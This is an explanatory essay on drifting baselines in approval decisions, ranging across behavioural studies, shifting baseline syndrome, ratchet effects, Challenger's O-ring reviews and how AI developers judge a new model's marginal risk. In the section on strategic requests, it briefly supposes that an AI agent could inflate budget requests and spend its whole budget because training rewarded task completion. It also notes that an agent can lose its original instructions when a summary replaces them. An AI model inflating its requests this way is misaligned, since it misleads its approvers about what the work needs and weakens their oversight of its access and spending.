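Three further studies tested whether approvers had been deceived or had knowingly taken the money. In Study 2, 74 people stopped approving after round 12 and estimated the last four jars themselves. They were paid only for estimates within 10% of the truth. Their average estimate was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the sudden one. If these figures are sound, the gradual rise changed what people believed about the jar, but their estimates were still well below $14.

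Study 3 paid some of its 148 participants a fixed fee, so they gained nothing by approving. They approved less often than participants with the original payments, but the gap remained. With the fixed fee, 31% approved after the gradual rise and 16% after the sudden one, compared with 56% and 32% under the original payments. People who saw the gradual rise also decided faster, averaging 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4. When they later completed word fragments such as "FR___", they produced fewer words related to dishonesty. Gino and Bazerman took both results as signs that the approvers had partly failed to notice an ethical question. In Study 4, 65 people earned $1 for each correct decision, and 19% approved after the gradual rise compared with 3% after the sudden one.

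Even if we take these figures at face value, failure to notice gradual change doesn't explain why approvals in Study 1's gradual group more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, though the estimates hardly changed. Approvals also rose from 3% to 24% in the group that had just seen a sudden jump. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may become less sensitive when a violation repeats. If so, a large departure could also come to seem normal after a few rounds, and the size of the steps would matter less than their title implies.

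The task also differed from judging amendments because each photograph gave the approver fresh evidence of the true amount, so nobody needed to remember an earlier version to detect the inflation. An approver of plan amendments often has no such evidence in view, since the latest request may not mention the first approved cost.

### The failed replication

In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the findings, writing that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims." He had taken part in a direct replication of a "representative study" from the article, and it did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page of the Many Co-Authors project, in which Gino's collaborators record where the data for their joint papers came from. According to his entries, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had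 access to the raw data.

Gino's other work had already come under investigation. According to The Atlantic, an internal Harvard Business School report concluded that Gino had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino has denied any wrongdoing. The article on jars of pennies was not one of the four, so that finding does not establish that its data were false. The stronger reasons to set the article aside are that it failed to replicate and that its co-author no longer supports it.

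A replication of another of their joint articles also failed. Li, Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, tested whether people judge a decision as less ethical when it leads to a bad outcome by chance (*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, 2025). Their main planned analysis did not reproduce the original finding, but this result does not bear directly on gradual change.

Without the 2009 results, the hypothesis that approvers accept a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one loses its main experimental support. The failed replication does not prove the opposite, because it repeated only one of the four studies, and a task with pennies could miss an effect that appears when a reviewer knows the people involved, has many other requests to read, or has already defended earlier approvals.

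### Auditors and financial executives

Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Why financial executives do bad things*, studied people whose work is closer to the situation Gino and Bazerman had in mind. Their first study tested whether financial executives would misreport earnings, with and without a slippery slope of earlier minor indiscretions, and under different tones set by the chief financial officer. Executives were willing to misreport when the tone was positive (the officer was kind to employees and not aggressive about earnings), with or without a slippery slope.

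In the second study, auditors evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions. They did not react to the slippery slope, but they assessed a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone. This suggests they were watching for the wrong warning sign, because the executives in the first study had been willing to misreport under a positive tone.

The auditors' result does not support the idea that professional reviewers accept more when changes come in small steps. But these auditors also did not treat a series of small steps as a warning, as a careful auditor might.

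Other research concerns the person who makes the changes. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) examined whether people's own misconduct grows gradually from one transgression to the next. It attributed this growth to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. This may help explain why someone would submit increasingly doubtful requests. It doesn't show that another person would approve them, because the approver did not commit the earlier transgressions and has less need to excuse them.

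### Change blindness and moving standards

Gino and Bazerman based part of their argument on vision research. They cited work published in 2000 by the psychologist Daniel Simons showing that people often fail to notice gradual changes in front of them, a failure psychologists call change blindness. In such experiments, viewers watch a scene in which something slowly fades or changes colour, and many cannot say afterwards what was different.

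Findings about vision may not apply to judgement, and Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that the processes in their own case might not be perceptual. An approver has to decide on a request that states what will change, whereas someone watching a scene receives no signal at the moment of change. Change blindness is more relevant when an agent alters its work without asking, or when the approver sees only a fresh copy of a long plan with no changes marked. Even then, software can compare two stored versions and list every difference, however gradually the plan changed.

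Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, studied a different problem, in which people can see the items clearly but their standard for judging them shifts. They showed people long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. With the dots, the shift occurred even when people were warned about it, and when they were instructed and paid to resist it.

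In one of the experiments, people decided whether to approve proposals for scientific studies, and the share of unethical proposals fell as the series went on. The reviewers began to reject proposals that they would have accepted earlier. They became stricter, which is the opposite of the failure that people worry about with gradual decline. Their standard for what was ethical depended on the other proposals they had recently seen.

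A series of worsening amendments would reverse the conditions, because doubtful requests would become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If reviewers of plans behaved the same way, they would begin to accept requests they would once have rejected. This is plausible but unproven, because the experiment with proposals did not test the reversal.

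The mechanism would also differ from the one Gino and Bazerman proposed. A reviewer whose standard depends on recent requests could become lenient after seeing many bad requests from unrelated projects, even if no single plan had drifted. Comparing each plan with its original baseline would partly correct this, because recent requests don't change the baseline. The reviewer would still need a fixed limit, because the judgement that a 40% increase is "too much" could shift just as the judgement that a dot is blue can.

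### How much the case for a baseline depends on psychology

There is good evidence that people judge outcomes against a reference point, and fair evidence that this point moves towards the current state after a change. People who can see the starting value still give it a lot of weight. No reliable experiment shows that approvers accept a larger total change when it is split into small amendments, but the studies that found no such effect are too few to rule it out.

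Researchers could test this directly by having reviewers judge the same final plan, reached through either one amendment or eight. Some reviewers would see only the last approved version, and others would also see the original. If eight amendments led to more approvals only when the original was hidden, the cause would be missing information, which a better form could supply. If they led to more approvals even when reviewers saw the original, showing the baseline would not be enough, and the rules would have to limit the cumulative difference from it.

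The case for comparing amendments with the original baseline does not depend on that test, because even a perfectly attentive approver cannot see the cumulative difference by comparing each version only with the one before it.

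## Shifting baseline syndrome

The students who judged share prices for Baucells and colleagues could see the first price on a graph, and it kept about half the weight in their answers. An approver who joins a project late, however, may never have seen the plan as first approved. Ecologists have studied a similar situation since the 1990s, mostly by asking people of different ages how many fish or birds there used to be.

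### Pauly's essay on fisheries

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the problem in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), he recalled writing it quickly to fill a gap in a journal after another author failed to deliver.

Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists uses the size of fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline for measuring change. The next generation starts work after the stocks have shrunk and takes the smaller size as its baseline. If stocks fall by 30% during each career, only 24% of the fish remain after four careers, although each scientist may have correctly measured a decline of just 30%. The targets for rebuilding the stocks fall too, because each generation aims to restore them only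 to its own baseline.

Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to treat old accounts of catches as data and find ways to combine them with modern estimates. He pointed out that astronomers use eclipses recorded in ancient Sumerian and Chinese documents, while fisheries scientists dismiss old reports of larger or more plentiful fish as anecdotes. His later work reconstructing past catches revealed a related error. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization corrected its global figures for missing data in the present but not in the past, which made a steep fall in catches look like stability.

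### Not knowing, forgetting and getting used to it

In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston define the syndrome as a gradual change in accepted norms for the condition of the natural environment, caused by a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of its past condition. This lack of knowledge distinguishes the syndrome from a shift in reference point, after which a person may remember the earlier state well but no longer feel that it is normal.

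According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. The beginners were unaware of the decline rather than used to it.

In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues divided the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. The table shows how both forms apply to the database example.

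| Condition | What the approver believes when the eighth request arrives |
|---|---|
| Shifted reference point | The plan began at $10,000, but the current $18,280 now feels normal |
| Generational amnesia | The plan began at $16,771, its cost when this approver took over |
| Personal amnesia | The plan has always cost about $18,280, although this approver accepted it at $10,000 |

A reminder of the original figure would do little for the first approver, who already knows it. It would correct the other two.

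Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, also include change blindness and memory illusion in the syndrome. A memory illusion is a false recollection, such as a firm belief that the plan began at $14,000.

Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and any changes that people report must agree with the biological data. Without the data, a researcher could not tell whether younger people had missed a decline or older people had imagined one. If both conditions hold, a difference between what older and younger people report suggests generational amnesia, while a belief that present conditions also existed in the past suggests personal amnesia.

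The team applied these conditions in a Yorkshire village, where younger residents knew less than older ones about how the numbers of common birds had changed over 20 years. But in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warned against relying on older people's recollections, because time can distort both individual and collective memories. She preferred to base comparisons on long-term independent monitoring.

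### Surveys of fishers, birdwatchers and managers

The best-known survey comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) questioned 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest generation named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and about four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

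The catches are evidence of the decline itself, though older fishers have also had more days to land an exceptional catch. The evidence of amnesia is that few young fishers appreciated that large species had once been common or that sites near the shore had once been productive, even though older people in the same communities could remember both.

Soga and Gaston list similar age differences among fishers in Indonesia and Tanzania, and in knowledge of wildlife in Bolivia and of water supplies in Alaska. A more recent survey on the island of Maio in Cabo Verde fits this pattern. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports that catches and the maximum size of key species had fallen sharply since the 1970s, and that young fishers and fishmongers did not realise how much.

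Personal amnesia seems to be less common than generational amnesia. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found signs of generational amnesia. Only a few participants showed the personal form, in which they had a good idea of current bird numbers but recalled no change from the past (Anthropocene Magazine, *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome*, 2020). Older participants were more likely to know about the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit and to support their conservation.

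Other studies have looked for the syndrome and not found it. *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona* (Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues, 2025) compared fishers' accounts of six commercial species with scientific stock assessments. The two agreed closely enough that the researchers concluded the syndrome was absent from that fishery.

A null result for environmental managers is more relevant to approvers, because managers set targets as part of their job. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, managers' experience had no significant effect on their views of the current, maximum or target numbers of any species. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice. They found a hint of generational amnesia for one of the six species, and its baseline had moved up. Managers may do better than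 the public because they have counts to consult, which would fit Soga and Gaston's view that the fundamental cause of the syndrome is a lack of historical data.

Being close to something that changes does not seem to be enough to understand it. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in China, and checked their answers against measurements of habitat, water quality and fish species. Deeper engagement, such as longer visits and an interest in local nature, was associated with a better understanding of nature, but in most cases direct contact was not. People who relied on television and other media tended to have less accurate perceptions.

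These studies indicate that generational amnesia is real but avoidable. It appeared in many communities where the decline was large and people kept most of the knowledge in memory, but it was weak or absent in at least two groups whose work depends on knowing the numbers. Most of the surveys questioned people of different ages at a single time, so they can't track the loss of knowledge as it happens.

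### How soon unusual weather stops being remarkable

A baseline can also move within a few years, without a change of generation. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly Americans stop commenting on unusual temperatures. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared these counts with how far the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years differed from its averages for 1981 to 1990.

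People posted more about the weather when cold weather was colder than usual for the place and season, or when hot and humid weather was hotter than usual. But once a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, people there no longer posted more about the cold. Interest in unusual heat faded faster, though the estimates for heat were less precise.

From these results, Moore and colleagues estimated the baseline that people were using. It is a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier, where *T* is the temperature in a given year and the weights *w* add up to one:

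*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C every year. With equal weights, the baseline is always the temperature five years earlier, so each year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when the temperature has risen by 3°C. The estimated weights favour more recent years, which makes the apparent warming even smaller. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions century, an average of 26% of years seemed cooler than normal.

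People had not adapted to extreme temperatures. The researchers also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the weather.

Moore and colleagues' results are better evidence of changing expectations than of amnesia, because they did not measure memory. Someone who no longer posts about a cold March may still remember milder ones. The results also suggest that complaints are a poor way to monitor cumulative change. If an approver stops hearing complaints about a database's growing downtime, the downtime may still be doing harm.

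### Showing a gradual change as yes or no

A different display may make gradual change easier to notice. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. As the researchers explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, some participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures over the years, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two datasets.

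People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a small to moderate effect. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart was about ice. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual.

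A form for amendments could use the same device by stating whether each version was still within, say, 30% of the first approved cost. In the database example, the first three amendments would be marked "yes" and those from the fourth onward "no". This would make the drift easier to see but might make the fourth amendment seem unusually large. Also, both groups in the experiments saw a long run of years, and a better display cannot help an approver whose records begin at the sixth amendment.

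### Which past state should count?

Soga and Gaston write that there is no single correct or desirable baseline for nature, although the term "shifted baseline" suggests there was a correct one to begin with. People have shaped ecosystems for thousands of years, as *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* points out, so the ecosystems we see today are neither pristine nor simply degraded.

The choice of baseline year can determine whether a change counts as a gain or a loss. According to official figures that Gao and colleagues cite, the river at Harbin had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The number of species in 2020 was 88% higher than in 2000 and 14% higher than in 1990, but 19% lower than in the 1970s.

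Late baselines tend to make the present look better than it is. The writer George Monbiot complained to Oceana that North Sea fisheries use 1970 as their baseline, by which time mechanised fishing had gone on for more than a century. *How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* describes how places that had already lost their most vulnerable species by the 1970s look robust when measured from then, because they have had less left to lose.

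A baseline can be a place as well as a year. *Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends* (2026) deals with surveys that run from a forest into the surrounding land. Species from large forests spill far into that land, so a survey line that is too short can underestimate how much biodiversity has been lost to the change in land use.

Data alone can't settle which baseline to use. Jones and Cuypers (2025), in *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities*, use ecosystem change as an example of a judgement that relies on values where evidence is insufficient. Pauly's catch reconstructions start from 1950, when most countries had not yet industrialised their fisheries, and he has said that the starting point "will always be an arbitrary decision". He also doesn't think that every lost baseline is worth recovering. He regards it as progress, for example,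 that young people can't imagine smoke-filled restaurants.

The objection refutes the claim that the oldest known state is the right target. Ignorance of earlier states is still a problem, because a scientist who knows only the stocks of the 1990s has also chosen a baseline, but without knowing there were others. Someone who knows the stocks of both 1950 and 1990 can still decide 1990 is the realistic goal.

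### Why an approved plan is easier, and where the difficulty returns

An approved plan avoids much of this argument because it has a date and a text, so nobody has to choose a baseline year or reconstruct the baseline from old sailors' stories. Someone with authority also accepted the plan, which gives later approvers a reason to care about it regardless of whether it was natural or ideal. The company agreed to spend $10,000, and the agent had permission to do only what that plan described.

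The same difficulty arises when a project has more than one plan that could count as the original. The board may have approved an outline, a manager may have approved a detailed plan a month later, and a later rebaselining may have set a new official baseline. Each version is dated, written down and approved by someone with authority. Choosing between them means judging whose consent counts and for what, much as choosing 1950 or 1970 as the baseline year means judging which state of the sea to restore.

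The problem also returns when the plan depends on a measurement. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* criticises schemes that judge later change against a single year, such as Britain's Biodiversity Net Gain rules for developers, which rely on a single survey. If the company had measured its database's normal load during a quiet week, an ordinary week would look like a departure from the plan. Some systems have no original plan because they grew from an experiment that nobody formally approved.

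### When approvers would lose the baseline

Staff turnover is the closest parallel to Pauly's generations. Suppose the company forbids any total rise of more than 30% from the original cost, but a new manager takes over after every three amendments and assumes the plan they inherit is the original. The first manager sees the cost go from $10,000 to $12,950, a rise of 29.5%. The second sees it go from $12,950 to $16,771, also 29.5%. The third sees it reach $19,900, a rise of about 19%. All three believe they are comparing against the original, and none sees a rise above 30%. If the second manager had known the original cost, they would have had to refuse the first request they received, because it brought the total rise to 41%.

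The permitted rises compound from one approver to the next, just as they do between amendments under a step limit. The baseline comparison becomes a step comparison again, with one long step for each approver.

Turnover shifts the baseline only if newcomers have no record to consult or don't consult it. Records can be lost, or they can start too late. According to Soga and Gaston, most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity began late in the 20th century, when human impact had already passed half its present level. *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery* draws on 51 years of scientific fishing surveys, a long record for the field, but commercial fishing in the area began before the surveys did. An organisation can create the same gap by moving to new project software and importing only the current version of each plan, which the software then labels "version 1".

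Summaries are harder to guard against because nothing appears to be missing. Suppose someone updates a summary of the database plan after every amendment. The first version lists two systems, and a later one lists three because the agent has gained access to another. Every version is accurate, but a manager who reads only the latest can't tell that the third system was added later. An AI agent can lose its original instructions in a similar way when a summary replaces them in its working memory.

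An organisation can check whether its approvers have this problem by adapting Papworth and colleagues' two conditions. It would pick a plan that has changed substantially, ask the approvers to recall what the first version cost and covered, and compare their answers with the file. If long-serving approvers remembered the original and recent arrivals gave the figures from when they joined, that would point to generational amnesia. If the long-serving approvers also gave recent figures, they would have forgotten a plan they had approved.

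## Ratchet effects

In a ratchet effect, movement is easy in one direction and hard to reverse, so each new level becomes the floor for the next. An approver may therefore be unable to return a plan to its original baseline, even if they know what that baseline was. This differs from drift, in which a plan may move away from its baseline and later return because nothing blocks the reversal.

Suppose people propose 100 changes to the database project's $10,000 budget, each worth $100, and increases are as likely as cuts. If the company accepts them all, the final cost will typically be about $1,000 above or below the original budget, with either equally likely. But suppose the approver accepts every increase and refuses every cut, because by the time anyone proposes a cut, some team is already using the money. About 50 increases are then approved, and the cost reaches about $15,000. If the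 approver accepted half the cuts, the cost would still reach about $12,500.

The 50% rise in this example occurs even though nobody wants it, the proposals are unbiased, and the approver has a sensible reason for each refusal. A list of approved amendments would show only steady increases, so an auditor would also need the refused requests to find the cause. Competition can also prevent a reversal, as when AI developers lower their safeguards to match a competitor's and none wants to be the first to restore them.

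### Governments after a crisis

In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that wars had pushed British public spending up to new levels. In ordinary times, the level of tax people consider tolerable limits what a government can spend. A war makes them accept higher taxes, and by the time it ends they are used to paying them, so the government can keep much of the revenue for other purposes.

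*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, gives a broader account of the growth of government in the United States. According to the Independent Institute's summary, a series of national crises eroded the traditional barriers to that growth and left legacies that outlasted each crisis. Even if an emergency agency closed, the precedent for creating one and the public's greater willingness to accept it remained, so the next expansion met less resistance.

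How much government has grown depends on the measure. According to the Independent Institute, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. The US population more than doubled in that time, so the federal workforce shrank relative to it, although state and local employment grew much faster. Higgs argued that employment and spending figures miss part of the growth, because a government can also gain powers, for which there is no comparable data series.

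Critics doubt that crises were the main cause of government growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that most of the growth would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western countries were also well on the way to larger governments before 1914.

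In *Government Spending*, the economist Gordon Tullock described government spending as level from 1790 to 1929 and concluded that economists do not really know why governments grew afterwards. If he was right about the level period, it is evidence against a simple ratchet, because the United States fought both the Civil War and the First World War during it. Higgs's mechanism may still explain some expansions. But spending that stays high after a crisis does not prove that the crisis raised it, since it might have risen as much anyway. Settling that requires a counterfactual baseline, and Sweden is only a rough one.

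### Targets that follow results

The other use of the word comes from economic planning. In the Soviet Union, as Bhaskar (2014) recounts, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one for later years, which gave its manager less reason to produce more now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance as a partial basis for future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". In its simplest form, the rule is:

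*T*₂ = *T*₁ + λ(*y*₁ − *T*₁)

*T*₁ is this year's target, *y*₁ is this year's result and *T*₂ is next year's target. The planner sets *T*₂ by adding a share of the gap, *y*₁ − *T*₁, to *T*₁. That share is the adjustment coefficient λ, which is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the target stays at the original baseline whatever the result. If λ is 1, next year's target equals this year's result, so the planner measures the factory against its current state.

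Suppose a factory normally makes 100 units a year, which is also its target. Its manager gains $1 for each unit above the target and loses $1 for each unit below it. One year the factory makes 110 units, which earns the manager $10, and then it goes back to 100. If λ is 1, the next target is 110 and the manager loses $10. If λ is 0.5, the next targets are 105, 102.5, 101.25 and so on, and the manager's losses of $5, $2.50, $1.25 and so on also add up to $10. With any λ above 0, the manager eventually loses the whole reward, and a smaller λ only makes this take longer.

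The manager still gains a little by having the money sooner. If they discount future income at a rate *r* per year, the share of the reward they keep is *r*/(*r* + λ). The table uses *r* = 10%.

| Adjustment coefficient λ | Next target after a result of 110 | Share of the reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 17% |
| 1 | 110 | 9% |

The same shares apply to every extra unit in every year, so a manager who could always make 110 has little reason to reveal that. According to Bain, Miller and colleagues in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, the conventional wisdom is that such managers understate their capacity by producing less than they could.

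Under this formula, the target also falls after a bad year, so it isn't a ratchet in the strict sense. A one-way version would adjust the target only when the result exceeded it, so a single lucky year would raise the target permanently.

Later models let the planner choose the new terms after seeing the result instead of following a fixed formula. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start from the fact that a firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study two successive short-term contracts, the second written after the first result is known. A good first result suggests that the work comes easily to the agent, and the other party is then free to demand more.

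In experiments, people respond as these models predict, at least in some conditions. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market and almost none with it. This offers little reassurance to an organisation with a single approver, since its staff can't take their proposals elsewhere.

Evidence from working managers is less clear. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that targets went up after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to find their next target easier, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis that higher targets were punishing good work. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Whether a moving target makes people hold back therefore depends on whether they expect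 the person setting it to take the whole gain.

### O-ring erosion on the Space Shuttle

The best-documented ratchet in engineering concerns the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right booster failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the joint from its design to that launch.

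Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so the original baseline was zero erosion. When gas burned into a ring on the second flight, in November 1981, NASA did not discuss it in the readiness reviews for the third. After damage on the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away would still seal. NASA accepted erosion on the basis of that margin of about 5% and kept flying.

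The Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* records how officials described the damage before later launches:

| Launch | Deepest erosion of a main O-ring, in inches | Description in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 | Not mentioned in the next flight's reviews |
| February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| August 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 29 April 1985 | 0.171 | Problem "closed" |
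| August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| November 1985 | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

The damage did not rise steadily, and several flights had none, but the standard only loosened. A deep burn enlarged the experience base, and a later shallow one did not shrink it. By the end of 1985, a burn of 0.039 inches, which the design had never allowed for, no longer counted as an anomaly.

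The ring that eroded by 0.171 inches lost almost twice the supposed maximum, because the calculation assumed that the ring would seal and this one never did. The backup ring behind it held, but gas had eroded it too. NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup in these joints in December 1982, yet later reviews still cited the backup as a reason to fly. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded to the April burn by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal mark of a serious open problem, and then waived it for every later flight. He agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that the criteria for flight had gone up as the experience of erosion went up.

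In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the criteria in these reviews often developed a "gradually decreasing strictness". Officials took each safe return as evidence that the risk was small. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% on the engineers' estimate and nearly 100% on the managers', so the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence of which estimate was right.

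Feynman also objected to officials' claim of a "safety factor of three", which they based on one burn being only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. He argued that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam that was not meant to crack has cracked a third of the way through. The design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Officials had measured how much deeper the burn could go before the ring failed and ignored how far it already departed from the original baseline.

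Feynman found a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA had at first followed the US aviation regulator's practice, which required two samples to run without failure for twice the time being certified, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, that became the limit for those blades. Officials then proposed to count only a complete break as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that inspecting the blades between flights might reduce the cracks to a maintenance problem, but he doubted that anyone knew they always grew slowly enough. Because the definition of failure changed along with the limit, even an accurate record of failures would not have shown the decline.

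The Commission's report led many readers to conclude that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken safety rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan held that view when she began her research, as she later told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes learning from the archives that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's own rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that allowed an exception after extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" came from a standard procedure that NASA also applied to other parts of the shuttle.

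Vaughan found that, before launches, engineers repeatedly identified damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard and became a precedent for the next once a flight had succeeded under it. Managers and engineers made these judgements together, and the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had helped write the earlier assessments. She called the process the "normalization of deviance" and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, because the people involved had analysed the damage and believed it was safe to fly.

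Vaughan and Feynman disagree more about the people applying the standard than about the standard itself. Both describe past acceptance becoming a reason for further acceptance, and Feynman himself wrote that officials had "fooled themselves". Vaughan has strong evidence that officials followed the rules on waivers, but this does not show that the waivers were sound. The Commission found that the launch constraint never reached the top levels of review, although NASA required officials to report it. Vaughan attributes such gaps mainly to the organisation's structure, in which day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the highest.

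If she is right, following the rules more strictly would not have stopped the ratchet, because the approved procedure itself moved the standard. Reviewers would have had to keep asking why a ring designed never to burn was burning, and to notice that the earlier launches they relied on as precedents took place in warmer weather. The O-rings were at 53°F on the coldest earlier launch and at 31°F on Challenger's. Nobody had compared how often damage occurred at different temperatures. All four earlier flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

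### Reversibility and strategic requests

An approver who measures only the size of an amendment can miss a ratchet, a change that is hard to undo. Suppose the database agent asks to read a third system and, separately, to delete the old copy of the customer records. Neither request changes the cost, but the company can withdraw the access, whereas it cannot restore the records. Access can also become hard to withdraw once other teams rely on reports that the agent produces with it. The approver therefore needs to ask what it would take to undo each amendment now and in six months.

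An expiry date helps because the access ends unless someone renews it. NASA's launch constraint similarly required a new waiver for each flight, but Mulloy granted one every time. Renewal works as a check only if the approver compares the case with something other than the last renewal.

Proposers may also adapt to the rule. Under a 10% step limit on the current cost, an agent that needs a 4% rise has a reason to ask for 10%. If the current cost is $10,000, a 4% rise now would limit the total after the next request to $11,440, while a 10% rise would allow $12,100. If the approver bases each stage's budget on spending in the last one, the agent also has a reason to spend its whole budget. A contractor who is paid from the budget clearly benefits from a larger one. An AI agent might act the same way if its training had rewarded finishing tasks and larger budgets made that easier. In either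 case, past requests and spending are poor evidence of what the work needed, because the rule encouraged proposers to inflate both.

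## Marginal risk: judging a new AI model against earlier models or against a world without them

When deciding whether to release a model, many AI developers look at its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, rather than the total risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon adds a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but it may add very little if a competitor already offers a model that can do the same.

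### Why developers measure added risk

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing extreme risks such as AI-assisted attacks. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how these frameworks usually work. The company tests whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

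A company can consider marginal risk at two points in this process. It can define a dangerous ability by how much the model helps an attacker beyond what the attacker could do anyway. It can also judge the remaining risk by how much a release would add to the danger from models already available. The company can use a different baseline for each.

Total risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A difference in risk is easier to measure. Researchers can have one group attempt part of a dangerous task with the model while another uses only internet search, and compare the results. *MARIA* (2025) extends the idea to any AI system that replaces an existing process. An organisation can compare the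 two even when the correct answers needed to score either one are expensive or impossible to obtain.

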